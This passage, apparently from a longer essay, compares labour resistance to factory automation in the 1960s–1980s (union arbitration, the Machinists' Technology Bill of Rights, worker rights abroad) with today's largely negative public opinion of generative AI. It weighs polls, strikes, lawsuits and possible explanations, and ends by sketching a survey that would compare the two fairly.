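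The union won a similar case in the car industry after a company assigned an engineer to prepare the tapes that controlled a new machine tool. The arbitrator decided that working out distances, angles and the order of operations had always been part of a toolmaker's job, so the company could not entirely exclude toolmakers from programming. A union official said the decision would affect 100,000 jobs. Killingsworth doubted this, and programmers in offices did later take over much of the planning for numerically controlled machines.

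Skilled workers also defended the boundaries between their trades. Ford tried to create a job called "Automation Equipment Maker and Maintenance," which combined duties from seven trades. It kept the job at one new plant. At another, the union got Ford to drop the job but let the company assign tradesmen work outside their usual trades on automatic equipment. At an older plant, the union refused altogether, with strong support from the tradesmen.

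Automation could also weaken the strike, the union's strongest weapon. By 1962, telephone companies and gas and electric utilities were so automated that supervisors could keep essential services running during a strike, though repairs and installations had to wait. Killingsworth didn't expect most industries to reach this point soon.

He concluded that, with a few exceptions, negotiation and arbitration had contained the conflict over automation. He expected more trouble where several unions protected narrowly defined jobs, as in airline cockpits. In 1961 a strike over who would sit in the third seat of the new jets had shut down most major airlines. In 1982 two local branches of the Machinists' union held long strikes over changes to work rules that came with programmable automation.

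### Dissent in the 1980s

By the 1980s, fear of foreign competition had changed the debate over automation. In one study, the National Academies called rapid adoption of new technology "imperative" for growth in American jobs and wages, because the economy was much more open to trade than in the 1950s and 1960s. This argument made it harder for unions to oppose new machines without seeming to endanger their members' jobs.

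Mike Westfall, a UAW member, drove a truck inside Chevrolet's truck plant in Flint, Michigan, delivering parts to the assembly line. From about 1980 he campaigned against the way companies were introducing computers and robots. He mailed a monthly newsletter to union officials and appeared on local television. He also collected robot makers' brochures at trade shows and handed them out in the plant with the note "Read and pass on." Westfall called automation "a force of nature" and didn't want to stop it. He wanted companies to introduce it without ruining towns like Flint, and he thought they could use the machines and still create union jobs.

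White found that Westfall had made little impression on the UAW's leaders. Bob Breece, president of one Flint local, was as gloomy as Westfall about the future but said the union couldn't stop automation because the company owned the business. Al Christner, president of the local at Flint's Buick complex, was glad that his members weren't paying Westfall much attention, because GM's plants competed for work and too much labor trouble could send it elsewhere. "I don't want to give GM the impression we're against robots," he said. Given his explanation, a lack of protest at a GM plant is poor evidence that its workers approved of the robots.

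The UAW was also shrinking, from 1.5 million members in 1979 to 1.1 million by early 1984, a fall of about 27 percent. Annual sales by the American car companies fell by about a quarter, from 9.3 million to fewer than 7 million. Lower sales could therefore explain most of the membership loss, though the comparison is rough because the UAW also represented workers who made farm equipment and aircraft. Imports and recessions had reduced the companies' sales, and GM had moved some production abroad. Automation then reduced the number of people needed for the remaining work, and Ephlin expected further gains in productivity to eliminate jobs directly as long as sales stayed low.

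These causes combined in the production of car radios. GM's Delco division had moved the work to Singapore and Mexico because of American labor costs. In 1983 it announced that it was bringing the work back because it had automated most of the assembly. The new operation would employ 1,200 people at full production. Assembly by hand would have needed more than twice as many, but without automation Delco would probably have left the work abroad.

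The Machinists' union made the most ambitious demands. Its Technology Bill of Rights, which OTA printed in full, had ten articles for local branches to use in negotiations. Under these articles, workers would share the savings from new technology and have "an absolute right" to take part in decisions about introducing it. Employers would retrain the people they displaced, pay a tax on machines that caused unemployment and stop using technology to monitor individuals. In military factories, workers could negotiate over setting up committees to find civilian uses for the equipment.

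The document had little effect on at least one employer. In a 1983 negotiation in California, the union asked only for one of the document's more modest items, retraining for people whose jobs disappeared, and the company ignored the request. The union could not have won a tax on machines in a contract, because that would have required legislation.

Some union members objected to cooperation with management. UAW locals at GM plants in Michigan and California complained that managers had abused joint programs on working life, and called for the programs to be ended or reviewed. Myatt called the UAW's contract for GM's planned Saturn car factory a sellout. The union and GM had largely negotiated the contract before construction began. It set wages at about 80 percent of those in existing plants and gave managers wide freedom to reassign workers. In return, GM guaranteed the UAW the right to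 represent the factory's workers, which mattered to a union that had just lost more than a quarter of its members.

### Sweden, Norway, West Germany and Japan

American workers depended heavily on their union contracts, and only about a quarter of them had a union to negotiate one. In several other countries, national law or company custom gave workers a say before the machines arrived. The table summarizes OTA's account of the arrangements in the early 1980s:

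| Country | Main means of influence | What it gave workers |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | National laws and union agreements | Negotiation before an employer decided on major changes, including new technology |
| Norway | National law and technology agreements | Notice of technological changes, access to company data banks and a part in decisions about their jobs |
| West Germany | Elected works councils in each plant | Negotiation over major decisions at the plant |
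| Japan | Consultation within each company | Usually a transfer to another job instead of a layoff |
| United States | Union contracts | Bargaining over the effects of automation |

Sweden required employers to give six months' notice before dismissing more than 100 people, and shorter notice for smaller groups. Only three American states had laws on plant shutdowns. Sweden also taxed payrolls to fund research on working conditions. In 1981 a Swedish government commission supported using robots for heavy, monotonous and dangerous jobs but warned that computers made factory work more isolated.

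Norway's 1977 law went beyond consultation by requiring employers to try to avoid repetitive work and jobs in which a machine or conveyor set a pace the worker couldn't vary. No such law covered the workers on the automated line at the American car plant that OTA studied.

In 1974, the West German government began funding projects to improve working conditions. Unions and employers' organizations both supported the program, at least in principle. German managers had to negotiate major decisions with works councils, but the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) questioned how much say ordinary employees had in what the councils did.

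Japanese companies usually moved workers to other jobs when new machines arrived, but this was a custom and not a contractual right. As workers became more worried about automation, unions began to ask for written guarantees. Nissan's agreement with its workers required consultation before the company introduced labor-saving machines. It also barred the company from dismissing anyone, cutting pay or downgrading jobs because of the machines. These protections were limited because managers kept firm control of the consultations and, as Myatt pointed out, suppliers' employees were the first to lose their jobs when sales fell.

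Robots spread even where workers had stronger rights. The European countries in Acemoglu and Restrepo's study were ahead of the United States in adopting them. The US Office of Technology Assessment observed that in Japan, the companies with the most active quality circles, small groups in which workers solve production problems, were also the leading users of robots. Workers may have been more willing to help install a robot when they didn't expect to lose their jobs to it. But large, successful companies could also afford both robots and job security, so the observation doesn't prove that job security led to robot use.

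### Robots on television, controllers in cabinets

In 1983 OTA said that most people who had heard of programmable automation seemed to know only about robots. Myatt described the usual television report, in which a sweating welder appears beside a robot arm throwing off sparks. The robot replaces one visible person. Myatt thought networked control was more important but said it made "a lousy visual image." A lathe connected to a central computer looks the same as an unconnected one, apart from a cable.

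A PLC was even easier to overlook. It replaced relays inside a cabinet, its makers avoided calling it a computer, and few workers could identify it as the reason they had lost their jobs. Operators, engineers and instrument mechanics knew distributed control systems and SCADA well, but few other people ever saw a control room.

Workers did respond to the functions these systems performed. At the aircraft maker that OTA visited, a central system collected data from 66 numerically controlled machine tools. A panel above the shop floor showed which machines were running, stopped or running at less than 80 percent. "It's like having a big television camera looking over my shoulder," one machinist said. The company had agreed with the union not to use the data for discipline, and OTA thought this was one reason most workers accepted the system. But operators said individual supervisors could still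 use the data informally.

Westfall saw similar software at a Detroit trade show in November 1983. A salesman who mistook him for a GM manager called up one machine's output for each shift and asked why the first shift had made only 195 pieces: "Is the operator at fault?" The software collected machine data as SCADA systems do, and it worried Westfall for the same reason it worried the machinists.

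The wider public's view is harder to establish. The automation commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in 1966 that "the vast majority of people" accepted technological change as beneficial, but he cited no poll. McGee's "automation panic" suggests a more anxious public, though newspapers and interest groups may have been more alarmed than the public was. Neither description shows what share of people were worried, or whether they feared for their own jobs or for jobs across the country.

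Surveys give only partial evidence of what workers thought of automation. In 1982 a joint UAW-Ford center reported that employees thought the company's employee involvement program was good for their jobs, but the center was part of the same union-management partnership as the program, and the question was about the program, not automation. The US Office of Technology Assessment noted that less was known about non-union workers. Those it interviewed in small metalworking shops seemed to accept that more automation was coming, whether or not they liked it.

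## Why generative AI has been received differently

Little evidence exists of what the public thought of automation in the 1960s and 1980s. Pollsters now ask about AI many times a year, and in the United States the answers are mostly unfavorable. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organization. In late September 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 8 percent said too slowly and about a quarter said at the right pace. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said it was developing too fast.

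### American opinion

A single poll can mislead because small changes in wording change the answers. Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys of randomly chosen participants in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. More Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the question. Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did. Another 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited, a ratio of nearly six to one. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55 percent said more harm and 34 percent said more good, a ratio of less than two to one.

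Pew Research Center has asked its question every year since 2021:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Gallup and Bentley University ask a different question in their surveys. According to the news site Semafor, attitudes in those surveys improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, when nearly four in ten adults said AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent.

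Many people still use AI. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that roughly a quarter of American adults used chatbots every day. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that use was rising while opinions worsened. These trends are compatible because an office worker can save an hour by having a chatbot draft a report and still worry that employers will soon need fewer people to write reports.

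### Opinion in other countries

Outside the West, opinion is much more favorable. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of the 37 countries in a Gallup survey. In 25 of those countries, most people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but most expected it to be good for their country in only 18. Gallup is running its worldwide AI questions in partnership with Microsoft, according to Lau and Nugroho in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. Microsoft sells AI, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

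Other surveys confirm the regional pattern. In Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a review of several large surveys, finds that Southeast Asians are consistently the most optimistic. Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026) notes that Gallup itself found high levels of worry in Western countries.

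Optimism about AI doesn't extend to jobs. Pew also surveyed 37 countries and found pessimism about both employment and inequality, as Lippert (2026) reports in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. Europeans were more divided when asked specifically about generative AI and job security. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight countries in which, on average, a third saw generative AI as a job opportunity, a third as a threat, and a third as both.

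### Strikes, lawsuits and layoffs

Hollywood's writers and actors organized the best-known resistance, going on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The writers won a rule that studios can't require them to use it, and the actors won the right to refuse digital replicas of themselves and to be paid if they agree to them. Neither contract banned the technology, because both groups, like the factory unions of earlier decades, bargained over the conditions of its use.

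Authors and artists who had no such contract sued over the use of their work to train AI models. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully purchased books was fair use, so the settlement compensated authors for the piracy and didn't establish a right to payment for training.

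Layoffs have caused wider alarm, although the numbers are still small. *Fortune* reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so AI would account for about 0.3 percent of the total.

The companies' explanations may not be accurate. Some executives may prefer to blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, much as Armour set up an "Automation Fund" in 1959 after closing plants that had hardly any automatic equipment. Others may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. The count also leaves out people whom companies never hired.

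### Asking the same people about robots and AI

If generative AI has a worse reputation than factory automation, surveys covering both should show it. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a January 2024 survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked how new technology and automation affected five aspects of people's work, on a scale from negative to positive. For each aspect, they subtracted the percentage of negative answers from the percentage of positive ones. For example, if 45 percent of workers expected automation to make their work safer and 15 percent expected the opposite, the net result would be +30.

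Here are the results for six of the countries:

| Country | Safety and comfort | Pay | Autonomy | Learning and career growth | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +30 | −1 | +14 | +35 | −5 |
| United Kingdom | +29 | +3 | +19 | +34 | +1 |
| Japan | +34 | +7 | +16 | +25 | +2 |
| Germany | +33 | +10 | +20 | +35 | +11 |
| Italy | +46 | +18 | +40 | +36 | +14 |
| Poland | +48 | +17 | +25 | +43 | +49 |

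Workers reported more benefits than drawbacks almost everywhere. The only negative results were for pay and job security in the United States. Poland's +49 for job security is hard to believe, since the next highest country, Spain, was at +20. The average for the other eight countries is only about +7, so workers were much more confident that automation would make their jobs safer and more comfortable than that they would keep their jobs.

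Amazon, which uses large numbers of robots in its warehouses, sponsored the survey. The researchers say they designed it and did the research independently, and they published some results that Amazon might not welcome. About half the workers, for example, chose "increased layoffs" as one of automation's effects on the economy.

A more serious limitation for comparing robots with AI is that the study's main question covered robots, software and AI together, so a worker who liked robots but feared chatbots might have given a neutral answer. More than half of the participants were American, and about four-fifths had office jobs, so the results do not represent factory workers' opinions of factory machines.

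HRKatha, a human resources magazine, describes a newer survey that separates the technologies. It was conducted online in 2025 among adults in Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Thirty-four percent considered AI the biggest threat to society, down from 38 percent a year earlier, while 30 percent chose humanoid or service robots, 19 percent self-driving cars and 16 percent industrial robots. Respondents thus named AI about twice as often as industrial robots, which factories have used for decades. The question was not about respondents' own jobs, and an online sample may not represent people who rarely use the internet.

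Nearly half of UK workers still fear that robots could replace their jobs, according to a survey of 18,000 people in nine countries in late 2025 (Furney, *‘Nearly half’ of UK workers fear robots could replace their jobs*). Workers' views on AI depend on the task. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked Americans in many occupations which of 844 tasks they would like AI to do. They welcomed help with some tasks, especially when it would free time for more valuable work, but 28 percent expressed fear or other negative feelings when asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work.

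### The jump in 2023

According to Pew's figures, American concern rose suddenly between 2022 and 2023 but did not rise further as the technology spread. Any explanation has to account for both. High unemployment made the automation alarm of the early 1960s believable, but it can't explain the recent rise, because American unemployment was below 4 percent throughout 2023.

In that one year, millions of people tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released a much stronger model, the Hollywood strikes began, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The timing fits several explanations equally well, so separating them requires other evidence.

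### Office work

Factory automation mostly changed jobs that involved making or moving things. Generative AI writes, draws and programs, which exposes people who had felt safe from automation. About 60 percent of office workers worry that generative AI could take over their work, according to *White-collar Employees Now Fear Automation More Than Blue-collars*, from the consultancy Oliver Wyman Forum. Manual and service workers used to be more worried than office workers.

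But the exposure of office work to automation can't explain the difference by itself, because an earlier technology, robotic process automation, also affected offices and caused little protest. This software does routine clerical tasks, such as copying figures from an invoice into an accounting system. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites an analysis of more than 95,000 news articles about the technology. Coverage was enthusiastic at first and then became more realistic, without a dramatic backlash. Newspapers may have paid little attention to the clerks affected, and the software couldn't do journalists' own work.

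Armstrong and colleagues also found little difference between office and physical workers. Among people who often did routine tasks and seldom solved complex problems, the net result for job security was −5 in office jobs and −6 in physical ones. They did this survey only 14 months after ChatGPT came out, so office workers' views may have changed since, and they didn't ask about generative AI separately. The evidence suggests that generative AI has given many office workers a worry that factory workers already had, but it doesn't show that office workers feel it more strongly.

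### A product everybody can try

Generative AI has probably drawn more attention than PLCs largely because people know about it and can try it themselves. Anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot to do part of their job and judge the result, whereas PLCs sit in cabinets and most people have never heard of them.

Visibility also seems to affect how people feel about robots. In a survey by the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy and the pollster YouGov, which Semafor reported on in 2026, most Americans said they would be comfortable with robots in a grocery store's stock room or loading dock, but only 39 percent said so about robots at the self-checkout. Visibility may not explain the whole difference, because customers may also have practical objections to a robot at the checkout, such as the difficulty of getting help.

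The effect of using AI is less clear. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in Gallup's survey, people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. This does not show that use causes fear, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways. Armstrong and colleagues found that individual workers with more exposure to AI and robots at work were more positive about automation, perhaps because optimists seek out such jobs. American use of chatbots has also grown substantially since 2024 without any increase in Pew's measure of concern. Visibility is a well-supported explanation for why so many people have an opinion about AI, but a weaker explanation for why that opinion is negative.

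### Speed

Factories took about three years to install the first 2,000 programmable controllers. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one controller may run a production line where dozens of people work. But a factory had to buy and wire each controller, while using a chatbot required only a web browser.

Many people do say the speed bothers them. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, and a slight majority told the Quinnipiac University Poll that it was developing faster than they had expected. These answers are direct evidence of unease about the pace, but weak evidence that it caused people's dislike of AI. Someone who dislikes AI because it might take their job will naturally also think it is developing too fast.

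### One system for many jobs

An engineer writes a PLC program for one machine, and the controller follows the same rules in every scan. A language model can do work as different as drafting a contract and writing software, and it may invent facts in either. A welder in 1983 could see which jobs a robot arm was able to do, but an accountant today can't know which tasks next year's model will handle. That uncertainty makes it harder to choose a safer career.

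The seven-country survey described by HRKatha fits this explanation. People worried most about AI and about humanoid and service robots, which could do many kinds of work, and least about industrial robots, which usually repeat one task. But people know humanoid robots from frightening films, and may worry less about industrial robots because those have existed for so long. The explanation is plausible, but no survey has tested it by describing a specialized and a general system to similar groups of people.

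### Other people's work as training data

Writers and artists object that companies built the models from their work without permission and now sell a substitute for it. Nobody made quite the same complaint about PLCs, which were not sold with programs copied from workers. The closest parallel is record-playback, which copied a machinist's movements. That method left the machinist in charge of the program, as David Noble argued, whereas writers have no such control over models trained on their books.

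Lawsuits show that the grievance matters to creative workers. It probably matters less to a nurse or a truck driver, whose work a language model hasn't obviously copied. None of the five surveys in Roser's comparison measures it, so its influence on the general public is unknown.

### Fear of catastrophe

Opponents of factory automation feared poverty and boredom. Even the Triple Revolution memorandum treated automation and modern weapons as separate revolutions. AI raises fears of both poverty and destruction. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll reported by Roser, 38 percent of Americans were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

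The question mentioned human survival, so the 73 percent includes people who might never have raised it unprompted. Some may also have said they were "somewhat concerned" because they see a small chance of disaster, not because they expect one. The result is still strong evidence that fear of catastrophe is now common, and there was no comparable fear of controllers or robots.

Public attention to such dangers may be growing. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also from September, found that 53 percent of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. But "risks" can include lost jobs, so a rise in this measure wouldn't show how much of the public's hostility comes from fear of extinction.

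### Warnings from the makers

The first PLC companies avoided the word "computer" to reassure their customers, whereas the heads of AI companies often say that their products will transform the economy and could be dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Such statements have probably affected public opinion of AI.

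The best available experiment suggests that forecasts of AI's arrival have only a small effect on people's concern about their jobs. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang had 2,440 American adults read forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read that it was coming soon were only slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation. The forecasts made no meaningful difference to when participants expected job losses, or to their support for retraining or a universal basic income.

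Reading one forecast differs from hearing them for years, and many participants had probably seen similar predictions before the experiment. Workers also don't automatically believe executives' predictions. Future of Good's *Will AI automation really kill jobs?* reports that 2,519 working Canadians, surveyed about the forecast that half of entry-level jobs would disappear, reacted with a mix of concern, skepticism and cautious optimism. Executives' predictions may have helped set the terms of the debate in 2023, but the evidence that they changed many people's minds is weak.

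### Unions

About one in ten American workers belongs to a union, down from about a quarter in the early 1980s, and unions are especially rare in software and finance, where AI is spreading quickly. Workers without a union contract can't bargain over notice or retraining, so the dispute may move into politics, the courts and the press. Consistent with this, Hollywood's unionized screenwriters won rules on AI through a strike, while book authors sued Anthropic.

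Workers' limited influence over new technology doesn't explain public opinion. American unions didn't suddenly weaken between 2022 and 2023, and people in Western Europe, where unions and works councils generally have more influence, are also worried. In another part of the MIT study, Armstrong and colleagues described an imaginary new technology to workers. Telling some of them that they could help decide how to use it made no significant difference to their expectations. A second group, told that their employer would pay a bonus for higher productivity, was more positive, but only by about 0.05 points on the five-point scale.

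The researchers note that a sentence in a survey may be too weak a substitute for real influence. A union contract also offers much more than a chance to comment. The loss of union coverage therefore plausibly explains the form the protests have taken, but it probably doesn't explain much of the fear.

### Electricity bills and distrust

Some opposition to AI has little to do with what the technology does. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37 percent of people said they would support a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if the center added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50. In the same poll, 29 percent gave higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent gave blackouts, and 21 percent gave job loss. The questions about data centers had probably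 made people think about electricity, but the answers still suggest that not all hostility to AI is fear of automation.

Concern about data centers' electricity use can't explain the jump in Pew's figures, because data centers became a major local issue only later. Distrust of the people in charge may explain more. Semafor reports that 27 percent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and Labow reports that 39 percent trust neither political party to handle AI well. Answers to similar questions from the 1960s or 1980s would be needed to show whether trust was higher when factories automated.

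### The case that little has changed

There is a good argument that AI is the latest stage of automation, and that its reception looks different mainly because people have forgotten the earlier stages. Comparing generative AI with the PLC exaggerates the contrast, because "AI" names a whole field, while the PLC was one component of what people called "automation." A poll today about graphics processors, the chips that run language models, would also find little public anger. The proper comparison is between AI now and automation in 1964, when Congress created a national commission to study it.

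Many of the complaints about industrial automation were the same as those about generative AI, such as lost jobs and constant electronic monitoring, and the proposed remedies already included a guaranteed income and a tax on machines. These protests may seem minor now because the mass unemployment that protesters warned of didn't happen in the following years.

Social class may also have affected whose fears of automation were heard. Mike Westfall relied on a newsletter and local television, and the grain unloaders who lost their jobs at Thunder Bay were almost absent from the national debate. Generative AI threatens the work of journalists, novelists and screenwriters, who can describe their situation to millions of people.

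Finally, survey questions differ from one technology to another. Pew asks about AI in "daily life," which brings to mind false information and children's homework as well as jobs. The MIT researchers asked about a person's own work and got much more favorable answers. When the Pittsburgh Robotics Network, an industry group, asked about robotics and AI together, Americans were almost evenly split on whether the effect would be good or bad, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Americans See Promise in Robotics* (2025). Only 12 percent expected AI to displace their own jobs. Yet nearly eight in ten told Gallup and Bentley that AI would reduce the total number of American jobs. Because one question concerned people's own jobs and the other concerned jobs nationwide, a careless comparison of the two figures could make the public seem either calm or very afraid.

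This argument rebuts the idea that people quietly accepted factory automation. Its point about class explains press coverage better than public opinion, because random surveys give a machine operator the same weight as a journalist and still find that Americans dislike AI. Two results are also hard to reconcile with the argument about wording. Concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 even though the wording of Pew's question stayed the same, and respondents in the seven-country survey chose among AI and robots in a single question.

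But neither result compares AI with automation when automation was new. Industrial robots have been in factories since the early 1960s, and people may worry about them less because they have had time to get used to them. Americans asked in 1983 to choose the most threatening technology might have picked industrial robots as often as people now pick AI. The evidence shows that people today fear AI more than industrial robots, but it is still unclear whether they fear it more than their parents feared automation.

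### What a like-for-like comparison would require

Researchers could settle part of the question with one survey. They would divide a random sample into groups and ask each group identically worded questions about a different technology, such as an industrial robot, a control system that runs a production line, or an AI system that writes reports. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of more than about 4 percentage points between groups would be unlikely to arise by chance.

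The survey would need enough factory and office workers to compare the two groups, and separate questions about a person's own job, other people's jobs and society. The researchers could also vary whether the description of the same AI system mentions that it learned from other people's writing, or that it can do many different jobs. Changing these facts one at a time would measure how each affects people's worry.

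Researchers could compare resistance to each technology by counting strikes, grievances and contract clauses per 100,000 workers whose jobs it affected. They would need to count them at similar stages, such as the first four years after a technology became common in an industry. Attention, which was far greater for Hollywood's strikes than for the Machinists' long strikes in 1982, is a poor measure of resistance.

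The comparison with the past is the hardest part because researchers can't survey the workers of 1964 today. A long series with unchanged wording helps a little. Since January 2021, YouGov has asked working Americans how worried they are that their work could be automated within their lifetimes, and Our World in Data charts the results. The series covers the period before and after ChatGPT, but the question doesn't distinguish AI from robots, and the data begin half a century after the first PLCs. Researchers could extend the comparison further back by finding the exact questions that pollsters asked about "automation" in the 1960s and 1980s and asking a random sample the same questions today.
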